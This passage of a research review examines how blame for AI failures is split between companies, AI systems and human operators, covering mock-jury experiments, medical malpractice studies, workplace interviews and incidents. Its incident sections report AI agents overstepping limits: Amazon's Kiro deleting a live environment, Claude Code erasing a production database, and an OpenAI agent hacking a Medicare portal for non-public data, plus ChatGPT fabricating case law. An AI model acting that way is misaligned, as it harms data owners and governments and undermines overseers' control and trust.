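The second juror raised everyone's blame in the same proportion. By the first benchmark, 8 points of blame leaked to the victim and the user, but by the second, none did. With the third juror, blame leaked by both benchmarks, and the company's original share fell.

Many jurors behaved like the second one, so the overall estimate depends heavily on the benchmark. By the first benchmark, blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgments, or 73 percent. By the second, it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27 percent, after excluding two judgments that gave the AI all the fault and so left nothing to scale up. The choice between benchmarks is partly moral. The first suits someone who thinks a company should answer for everything its AI does, and the second suits someone who thinks the AI's share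 of the fault belongs to nobody in particular.

The lower figure understates leakage in one respect. A share of zero stays zero when scaled up proportionally, so if a juror gives the company nothing in both rounds, the second formula gives zero leakage, wherever the AI's share went. In two of the four cases, the researchers described the company as playing no part in causing the harm, so zero was a natural answer.

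Neither percentage measures moral crumple zones directly, because both include blame that shifted only to the victim. The user is the person closest to an operator in these cases. Blame shifted to the user, alone or along with the victim, in 48 of 97 judgments (about half) when measured against the first benchmark and in 16 of 95 (about a sixth) when measured against the second. The study also had no group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the shift may have come from people changing their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI's removal.

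In a third round, the jurors used an on-screen calculator that showed how their percentages would translate into money. Some learned rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies a victim any compensation if she is at least half at fault. Only 10 of these jurors' 258 judgments moved across the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not learned of such a rule. From this, Nguyen and colleagues argue that lawmakers could safely make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, so that a victim could collect her full damages from either one. She could then recover money from the company even if the jury had put most of the fault on a user with no savings. But the user would still carry the blame in the verdict, and any blame that shifted to the victim would still reduce what she received.

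### Reviewers and users of AI agents

The human in a car has an obvious duty to watch the road. Two studies from 2026 involve people whose duties or powers are less clear, and in both, the human sometimes gets less blame than the machine.

In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 adults read about a legal recommendation that turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, a human reviewer weighed the evidence and used AI only to find and organize documents. In a second, the AI drafted the recommendation and the reviewer could check and reject it. In a third, the AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming. Across the three versions, the responsibility participants assigned to the reviewer fell from 5.56 on a seven-point scale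 to 4.44 and then 3.87, while the responsibility they assigned to the AI rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then 4.76.

The reviewer in the third version is in much the same position as the insurer's employee, and participants held the AI more responsible than the reviewer. They could do so because they had read how little she was expected to do. A reader of the insurer's report, which lists only "reviewer error", wouldn't know this. The versions differed in several ways, so the study can't show whether the AI's larger role or the reviewer's smaller authority mattered more. Participants were aged 18 to 35, and Liu and Li kept incomplete records of why 18 potential participants dropped out.

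In Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants assigned blame for a theft from hacked bank accounts. When a user asked an AI agent to make money and the agent chose to do it by hacking, participants gave the agent 74 points of blame and the user 50. When the user ordered the hacking, they gave the user 87 and the agent 47. Participants therefore blamed the user less than the agent when her instruction was innocent, even though she was the human nearest to the harm.

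Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI told a human to make money and the human chose hacking. The human got 94 points of blame, about 20 more than the agent had received for the same choice. Carro and Lagnado suggest that this is because people see an AI as less free to do otherwise. In another version, they added the AI's developer, who had skipped security tests before releasing it. The user's ratings fell, even though the user had also left the agent unsupervised in this version, and the agent's ratings barely changed.

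That last result may help explain why Beckers and colleagues' participants were so lenient toward the car's manufacturer. They could blame the manufacturer, but the story didn't mention anything it had done wrong, whereas the developer in Carro and Lagnado's study had a specific failing. If this is the reason, an operator's share of the blame depends a good deal on whether someone has investigated the company and published the results. No experiment here tests this directly by comparing the same crash with and without such findings.

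### People who judge themselves

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people considered a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful lending error. The stories didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when the teammate was another human.

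This held even when participants imagined being the team member themselves, with an increase of 7 to 10 points, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. Like Carro and Lagnado, Nyilasy and colleagues favor autonomy as the explanation. Participants saw the AI as bound by its instructions, so the human was the one who could have decided differently. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and they compared only members of the team, so the results can't show how much people would blame the bank that set the team up or the vendor that sold the AI.

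Students who had actually used an AI were less willing to accept blame. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) found that those with free use of ChatGPT tended to take credit for their correct answers and hold the AI responsible for their errors. Asking them to reflect on their decisions reduced this bias. These findings are compatible with Nyilasy and colleagues' result, because it is easier to accept blame in an imaginary bank than for one's own wrong answer. But that result may not predict what employees will do.

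The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues also had participants act as operators. Participants with two options felt about as responsible for a crash as those with six. Those with only one felt less responsible, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. A supervisor who feels that a crash was beyond her control may therefore not hold anyone else responsible for it. Faas and colleagues did not ask outsiders to judge the same crashes, so it is unknown whether an employer would have judged the operators as leniently as they judged themselves.

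### Hypothetical cases, lay judges and no penalties

Every study in which people judged others used invented cases. Awad and colleagues point out that responses to hypothetical cases are unreliable mainly when people predict their own conduct, and less so when they judge others. But people who hear about a real crash also see headlines and videos, such as the video from Tempe, and none of the vignettes included anything similar.

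The participants were mostly members of the public doing paid online surveys. Half of those in Beckers and colleagues' study were 25 or younger. Nguyen and colleagues required a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened their survey quit. None of these experiments tested accident investigators, prosecutors or managers, who decide what goes into a report and whether to bring charges or dismiss someone. The mock jurors worked alone. Real jurors hear lawyers argue for each side and then have to persuade one another, which could shrink or enlarge a bias of a few points.

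The ratings in these experiments also had no real consequences, since nobody lost a job or went on trial because of them and the mock jurors' damages were imaginary. People might consider the operator's circumstances more carefully if their answer could ruin her, or less carefully if they were angry about a real death. The scales also have no correct answer, so a human's 17 extra points could be unfair or deserved. To find out which, a researcher would have to combine the two kinds of experiment, first measuring how often trained people prevent a particular failure and then asking others to judge someone who did not prevent it.

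## Clinical decision support and malpractice judgments

Some medical experiments have measured how often doctors make mistakes when an AI system gives them bad advice. Separate experiments have asked mock jurors to judge a doctor who made a similar mistake. The results only partly fit the idea of a moral crumple zone, because the jurors were harshest on doctors who had rejected AI advice that turned out to be correct.

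### Why the doctor answers for the advice

Clinical decision support is software that advises clinicians on diagnosis or treatment. It may mark a suspicious area on a scan or suggest a drug dose, and the clinician accepts or rejects the advice. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) cites a World Health Organization principle that "the final decision should remain with humans". *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of most AI-enabled medical devices from August 2028. Sánchez adds that a clinician can satisfy such a requirement by countersigning a recommendation without examining it.

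A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach injured her. To identify a breach, courts traditionally compared the doctor's conduct with what other doctors customarily do, and some American courts now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. In the United States a jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on a court-appointed expert. In both countries the test concerns the doctor's conduct, and the software's performance matters only as part of the circumstances the doctor faced.

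AI advice makes that test harder to apply. Sánchez explains that using AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding information she had if she rejects a correct one.

The patient can also sue the software's maker, but one missed tumor doesn't prove that the product was defective. She would also have to show that a defect caused her injury even though a doctor made the final decision. American makers of medical devices can often argue that they had to warn the doctor, not the patient. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review covering the UK and Ireland, described courts as reluctant to hold the developers of healthcare AI liable.

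### What wrong advice does to accuracy

AI support often makes doctors more accurate. In a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan without it. But automation bias causes problems in the minority of cases where the AI is wrong.

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a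 system in hospital use would be, so the experiment shows that radiologists can be misled but not how often it happens.

An AI system can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Taib and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examine 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the typical reader caught 71 percent when working alone but only 39 percent with the AI. Here too, the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

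It is unclear how well training protects physicians from errors in AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Physicians who were offered advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for those offered unaltered advice. Because every participant had taken the training, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

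Specialist experience may help more. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of invented breast cases. Residents early in their training recommended the right next step in 77.3 percent of cases when the AI's estimate of cancer risk was sound and 45.3 percent when it was misleading. Among residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation, the figures were 90.7 and 89.3 percent. However, the residents were reading text, and the experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, who read images, were misled about half the time.

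The way software presents its advice also affects how often doctors follow it when it is wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis went along with it in 25 to 31 percent of cases. Those who saw a ranked list of five possibilities went along with the top one in 63 to 80 percent. The radiologists didn't choose the format, so whoever chose it shares responsibility for those errors.

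Doctors sometimes defer less to machines than to people. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from an AI than one from a colleague.

To test whether a radiologist deserves blame for missing a cancer that the AI did not flag, investigators could give other trained readers the same scan and the same AI output. The results from Taib and colleagues suggest that most of these readers would miss the cancer too, but that many would have caught it without the AI. The radiologist still made a mistake, but the software made it more likely, and a fair judge would take that into account.

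### The ovarian cancer case

Legal scholars have worried that doctors would be too afraid of lawsuits to follow AI advice. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that malpractice law favors standard care, so a doctor who accepted an AI's unusual recommendation would take on extra legal risk.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults and analyzed responses from 1,356. Each participant read one of four versions of a story in which a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer consults the hospital's AI system about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommends either the standard dose, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or a dose five times as large. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable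 physician could have made the same decision.

For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians imagined themselves as medical experts in the case, the role that matters most in a German court.

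| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI advised | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint on a seven-point scale.)

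All four groups thought accepting standard advice was more reasonable than rejecting it. With nonstandard advice, the choice made little difference. The 2020 group rated accepting it slightly but reliably more reasonable than rejecting it, and Tacconelli and colleagues found no reliable difference in any of their three groups. The scholars' prediction therefore failed, because no group judged doctors reliably more reasonable for rejecting the AI's unusual dose and giving the usual one.

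However, a doctor who rejects standard advice in this story also gives five times the normal dose, so the low ratings partly reflect the dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose with and without the AI's agreement isolates the AI's effect. At either dose, the AI's agreement raised an American doctor's rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and by 0.42 points in 2023. The general pattern held up, as Tacconelli and colleagues report, but the AI's influence shrank by about two-thirds. Americans may have become less impressed by AI in those three years, although the two studies also recruited through different companies.

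The German physicians were the most lenient group. When the AI had recommended the nonstandard dose, they rated it as highly as the standard one. But the physicians all came from four academic hospitals, and there were too few of them to detect small differences, so the result might offer only limited reassurance to a German doctor who wants to follow unusual advice.

The ratings also can't be read as verdicts. All but one of the averages are above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants saw even the doctors they judged most harshly as roughly reasonable. And neither experiment included a version without an AI system, so they can't show whether agreeing with the AI raised doctors' ratings or disagreeing with it lowered them.

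### The missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein and colleagues answered that question in 2025 by including a version without AI. They gave 1,334 people a story about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed abnormality, which was a brain bleed for 652 of them and a cancer for the other 682. Each participant read one of five versions and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

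| What the story said about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1 percent of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI caught it, but half of its alerts are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version. The share of people who sided against her was 16.6 percentage points higher when the AI had caught the bleed than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed it, the share was 6.3 points lower than with no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So in this experiment, agreeing with the AI helped the radiologist mainly because she avoided the penalty for disagreeing with it. The cancer story showed the same pattern, with slightly smaller differences.

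Information about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, especially in the brain bleed story. Once people knew that half of the AI's alerts were false alarms, they judged her about as they would have if no AI had been involved. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think "AI is magic" and have more sympathy for the radiologist when they learn that AI makes mistakes.

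That explanation fits the false alarms better than the 1 percent figure, which makes the AI sound reliable. People may instead have reasoned that if such a reliable system also missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see. If so, error rates help the defense only when the numbers are favorable. A radiologist who overruled an AI whose alerts were nearly always right might do worse if the jury knew how accurate they were.

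### One reading or two

In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's team changed only how the radiologist worked. All 282 participants read about a brain bleed that the AI flagged and the radiologist missed. For some, she had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already in front of her. For the others, she had read it without the AI, then read it again with the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. (In breast screening, "double reading" usually means that two different radiologists read the scan.)

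After one reading, 106 of 142 participants (about 75 percent) decided that she had breached her duty of care. After two readings, 74 of 140 did (53 percent). The second figure is close to the 56.3 percent for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment, though that experiment had different participants.

Participants were more lenient in the second version, even though the patient fared no better and the radiologist had missed the bleed twice. This may be because she had formed her own opinion before she saw the AI's result, or because they gave her credit for the extra effort. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since it changed both the number of readings and when she saw the AI's result.

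A hospital could also adopt the practice for medical reasons, because a radiologist who commits to a reading first may be harder for the AI to mislead, though the mock trial didn't test that. The practice would add reading time, and hospitals often buy these systems to save time. In the Swedish screening trial, AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. Bernstein said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice would have to weigh the extra reading time against the lower legal risk.

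### A radiologist's four outcomes

A radiologist can follow or overrule an AI system, and the system can be right or wrong. For a scan that may show a brain bleed, the four combinations lead to roughly the following outcomes.

| The AI | The radiologist | What happens to the patient | Where fault lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: flags a real bleed | Follows it | Gets the right diagnosis | Nowhere |
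| Right: flags a real bleed | Overrules it | Has a missed bleed | On the radiologist, according to 72.9 percent of mock jurors |
| Wrong: misses a real bleed | Follows it | Has a missed bleed | On the radiologist, according to 50 percent; the maker faces only a separate product claim |
| Wrong: flags a healthy scan | Overrules it | Gets the right diagnosis | Nowhere |

A radiologist gets no credit in court for correcting the AI, because a patient with the right diagnosis has no reason to sue. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans and half of its alerts are false, as some of Bernstein's participants learned. A radiologist who overrules all 50 false alerts and one correct one has prevented 50 mistakes and made one. Unless someone tells the jurors about the false alerts, they will hear only that the radiologist ignored a correct one.

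Hindsight also works against a radiologist who missed an abnormality. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote about malpractice suits in radiology, on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse the miss once they can see the abnormality themselves. An alert recorded on the same spot before the harm makes the abnormality look even more obvious.

The radiologist could also follow a false alarm. The patient then has unnecessary tests, which somebody pays for, and needless worry, but few people would sue over it. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, argued in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this encourages radiologists to go along with the AI and shift the burden to patients. Sánchez considers such defensive testing plausible but notes that nobody has measured it.

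### Blame for overruling a machine that was right

A radiologist who overrules a correct alert is not in a moral crumple zone, even though she is the one most likely to lose in court. The automated system did not fail, so blaming her does not protect it, and she had enough control to reject its advice. It is reasonable to judge her somewhat more harshly than a radiologist who had no warning, but how much more should depend on how often the warnings are right. The drop from 72.9 to 48.8 percent suggests that people had been assuming the warnings were right more often than the study's figures justified.

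The radiologist who misses a bleed that the AI also missed is the better candidate for a moral crumple zone. Mock jurors judged her about as they judged a radiologist working alone. Yet in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers missed far more cancers when working with an AI that flagged nothing than when working alone. If the same is true of brain bleeds, half of the mock jurors held the radiologist to her full ordinary duty for a mistake that the software had made more likely. The mock-jury experiment still can't show a complete crumple zone, because nobody asked the jurors about the hospital or the software's maker, so we don't know whether blaming the radiologist shielded either of them.

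In the ovarian cancer experiments, a doctor who gave a harmful dose on the AI's advice got a better rating than one who gave the same dose against it. If a jury excuses a doctor because she followed the AI's advice, and the patient can't prove that the AI was defective, the patient bears the loss and nobody is held responsible. That would be closer to a responsibility gap than to a moral crumple zone.

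These findings suggest that a doctor who cares only about avoiding lawsuits should usually agree with the AI, especially when it recommends standard care. Agreeing helps the patient when the AI is right, but the doctor is kept in the loop to exercise independent judgment when it is wrong. Malpractice law could therefore help turn doctors into nominal supervisors, who have the authority to overrule the AI but have learned that doing so is legally risky.

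There is little evidence yet that this has happened. Tacconelli and colleagues point out that physicians don't choose treatments by calculating how a court would see them, although hospital policies and insurers may pass the pressure on. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. But what people say about their trust is weak evidence of what they do, and the readers in the accuracy experiments might well have given the same answer.

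### From mock verdicts to real claims

None of these experimental percentages came from a court. Like the mock jurors in the general blame experiments, the participants answered alone, and they did not hear the rival experts whom Tobia and colleagues would expect at a real trial. Each experiment also used one or two stories. Jurors might judge a doctor differently if she was tired and working in a busy emergency room, or if the hospital had bought the AI system against her advice.

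Few cases have been decided that could settle the matter. Tacconelli and colleagues used invented cases partly because there were too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Most malpractice claims settle privately, and those that go to court can take years. Lawsuits also normally lag behind the adoption of a new technology. Berlin found that in Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than 10 years after doctors began using it, the first over CT scans after eight years, and the first over MRI after four.

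In September 2026, Sokol wrote in the medical journal *BMJ* that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, had received its first claims naming the use of AI as a possible factor, and that the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, had received complaints about doctors misusing AI. Sánchez, who describes the article, cautions that it is an opinion piece. The claims are allegations, and their outcomes will be weak evidence of how American jurors behave, because English judges decide negligence cases without a jury.

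According to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*, the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing legal claims, argues that doctors should not automatically be liable when a tool that someone else developed, supplied or installed contributes to harm. The government said it would review the society's recommendations. NHS Resolution has published guidance on how its schemes apply when hospitals use AI.

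Such claims may be hard to count. Someone asked NHS Resolution for the number of claims since 2014 in which technology, software or AI was a primary cause. The title of its published response lists equipment malfunction, problems with medical records and lack of facilities, none of which is specific to AI. A claim against a doctor who missed a bleed because the software missed it might not appear under any of them.

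Sokol advises doctors to write down why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and to give a reason other than the fact that the AI made it. These notes would help with a doctor's defense, because a court could see whether she had exercised her own judgment. They would also help an investigator see what the software had told her.

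## Studies and incidents of workers answering for AI systems

Doctors can overrule the AI systems they use, even if doing so is legally risky. At some banks, though, software approves or rejects loans, and employees who can't change the decisions have to explain them to customers. Researchers have interviewed and observed such workers. Several recent incidents also show whom companies and governments blame when an AI agent does damage.

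### Three roles for AI at work

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who had used an AI system in their jobs for at least three months. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and five had jobs the researchers grouped as management, ranging from crew members at a chain to a recruiting director. For each system, the researchers asked who made the important decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it, and who bore the consequences when the system failed. They sorted the answers by the role the AI played.

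| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker answers for | What the worker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant (healthcare) | The worker, with the AI's suggestions | Her own decision | Warnings about when the AI is unreliable |
| Arbiter (banking) | The AI | The AI's decision, to the customer | Reasons a customer can use, and a way to record exceptions |
| Manager (scheduling, hiring, allocation) | The AI, unless the worker can justify a different choice | Any departure from the AI's output | A way to see and challenge the AI's patterns over time |

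One banker explained that when the system turns customers down, they ask her why. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and he couldn't explain why. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the system's decisions missed those circumstances, but they had few ways to add the context or change the result.

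Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry," meaning that the worker still answers for an outcome after the authority to decide it has moved to the AI. Where the AI acted as a manager, workers could depart from its output, but doing so put a burden on them. The recruiting director said that once a recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

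Sixteen interviews can show that these arrangements exist but not how common they are. Each role appeared mainly in one industry, so the bankers' complaints may stem as much from banking as from the AI's role. The researchers did not interview customers or the people who had chosen the systems. Explaining an unpopular decision is also less serious than taking the blame for a failure, and a rejected loan may be the right decision. A moral crumple zone could easily form in the bankers' position, but the interviews don't document one.

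### Loan consultants who hid the AI

Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, observed similar changes over several years at three large companies. At a German bank with about 135,000 employees, loan consultants used to settle borderline cases themselves, for example by granting a loan at a higher interest rate. In 2017 management handed the decisions to an AI tool. Consultants now entered the customer's details and clicked a button. If the tool rejected the application, it produced a page of bullet points to help the consultant explain why.

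The bullet points often made no sense to the consultants. One consultant described the tool rejecting someone with an above-average income and no debts because of an "unstable financial situation". So the consultants hid the tool's output by turning the screen away from the customer. They gave their own reasons, such as a new income threshold or a poor credit history, whether or not these had played any part. When one customer objected that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that his credit history must contain something he didn't know about. The same researchers add in Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) that several customers noticed the consultants' confusion and that some moved to a competitor.

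The consultants made up explanations because they feared that customers would see no further need for them. Doing so also concealed the AI's part in the decision. Any complaint would have been about a credit record or a consultant, and anyone reading it would have had no reason to suspect the software. Although the consultants had no control over the decision, they chose how to explain it and can fairly be blamed for making up an explanation.

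Workers at a plant-breeding company sorted seeds by eye and hand until the company bought machines that evaluated each seed and sorted it immediately, leaving no chance to overrule them. At first the sorters blamed rejected batches on familiar defects such as color. The supply chain managers complained that knowing the defect was "color" didn't help them decide which country to send a batch to. The sorters then studied the machines' images, worked out which features indicated late or uneven growth, and began explaining batches to the managers at weekly meetings. They also took on validating the AI models when buyers complained. They still couldn't overrule the machines, but they could now base their explanations on what the machines had measured.

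Mayer and colleagues attribute the difference partly to contact. The sorters dealt with the same managers every week, whereas a consultant usually saw a customer once and got little feedback. The two workplaces differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that contact caused the difference.

### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, lost access to a system for tracking their spending. Amazon and some of its employees have given different accounts of the cause.

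The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* gave the employees' version. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that was normally required. One senior employee knew of at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

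Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It had already told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The company argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem, and stressed that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", although it had told the newspaper that "in both instances" the cause was user error. The two statements are compatible if the second incident did not affect customers, as Amazon had also said.

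The accounts agree on most of the facts but disagree about which of them was the cause. Amazon is right that the permissions mattered, since the agent could not have deleted the environment with narrower ones. But the permissions don't explain why the agent deleted it. To judge how far the AI was at fault, an investigator would need to know whether a competent engineer with the same permissions would have done the same, and neither account addresses this. Neither account identifies who set the permissions either, and if it was an administrator, "user error" blames the wrong person.

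Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that its procedures had been too loose, whatever the engineer did wrong. That remedy fits the employees' version of the incident better than it fits Amazon's own label.

The case meets only part of the definition of a moral crumple zone. The engineer had more control than the insurer's employee, who had eight seconds per letter, because Kiro asks for authorization by default. Amazon did not name anyone, and neither account mentions a punishment, so it is hard to call the blame excessive. The shielding is clearer, because Amazon sells Kiro to other companies and blaming "user error" protects the product's reputation.

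A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping website and app. A briefing note for an internal meeting mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" in connection with a "trend of incidents", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to a CNBC report described in Nolan's *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (2026). Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI, and that user error had again caused it, though the company's systems had allowed the error to do more damage than it should have. Whether the deletion corrected a mistake or hid a fact, later readers of the document would not learn that anyone had suspected AI.

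Alexey Grigorev, the coder in Nolan's headline, blamed himself. He was using Anthropic's agent Claude Code to update a website when it erased the live database, with years of course data. A small setup mistake on his new laptop had left the automation with wrong information about what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. Blaming himself seems fair, since he had chosen how much the agent could do without asking him. Whether the agent should have erased a live database so readily is still an open question.

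### The Medicare breach

When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, the public had no engineer in Grigorev's position to blame. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on June 19, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

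OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, but the company did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. The agency's staff overlooked the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Most of the public criticism went to OpenAI. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the company's response. Officials were furious that OpenAI had taken months to disclose the breach, according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Jha (2026), in *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, also questioned the government's defenses, asking who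 was responsible for keeping its systems secure.

Criticism does not always lead to a penalty. On October 1, VicNews published *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). Two months later, Information Age listed the consequences as a government taskforce, a rapid review by agencies, and a stronger push for an AI safety law in 2027, with no mention of a charge, fine or dismissal.

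Amazon attributed the outage to a user and denied that AI was the cause, while OpenAI's email to Services Australia attributed the action to the model: "An OpenAI model identified a way to make the server carry out instructions". OpenAI's wording is more open about what happened, but it leaves out the people who decided to run an agent without the usual safeguards.

The contrast fits the experiments by Awad and colleagues, in which people blamed a machine less when a human had also failed. But Amazon's outage affected only one of its own services, whereas OpenAI's agent broke into a government's computers, and that government could publish the company's emails. Those differences might explain why OpenAI was treated more harshly, even if the lack of a human operator to blame had no effect.

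### Lawyers who could have checked

Sometimes the person who signs off on an AI's output deserves the blame. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz had done the research, and Peter LoDuca had signed the brief without checking the citations. After the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases, the judge asked for copies, and the two lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not improper in itself, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

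LoDuca, like the insurer's employee, approved a text he had not checked. But he was not limited to eight seconds, and he could have looked up the cases in a legal database. The airline's lawyers looked for the cases and could not find them. Blaming the two lawyers who relied on the fake cases did not shield the AI either, because the case made ChatGPT's fabrications famous. The judge also punished them for choosing to stand by the fake court decisions after others had questioned the decisions.

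A junior lawyer would be harder to blame if her firm required her to use AI and gave her ten minutes to check forty citations. The court would still need someone to answer for the brief, but the partners who set the deadline would deserve more of the blame.

### Should every agent have a named owner?

Management advice on AI agents now often includes naming one person who answers for each agent. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 29 experts by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group. In the survey, 72 percent agreed that responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The article on the survey recommended that companies name an accountable human for every decision.

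Supporters of making workers answer for AI systems want to stop companies from evading responsibility. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* that an AI agent can't bear responsibility, so when a company assigns responsibility to one, nobody is responsible. They want companies to be able to trace every output to a named person.

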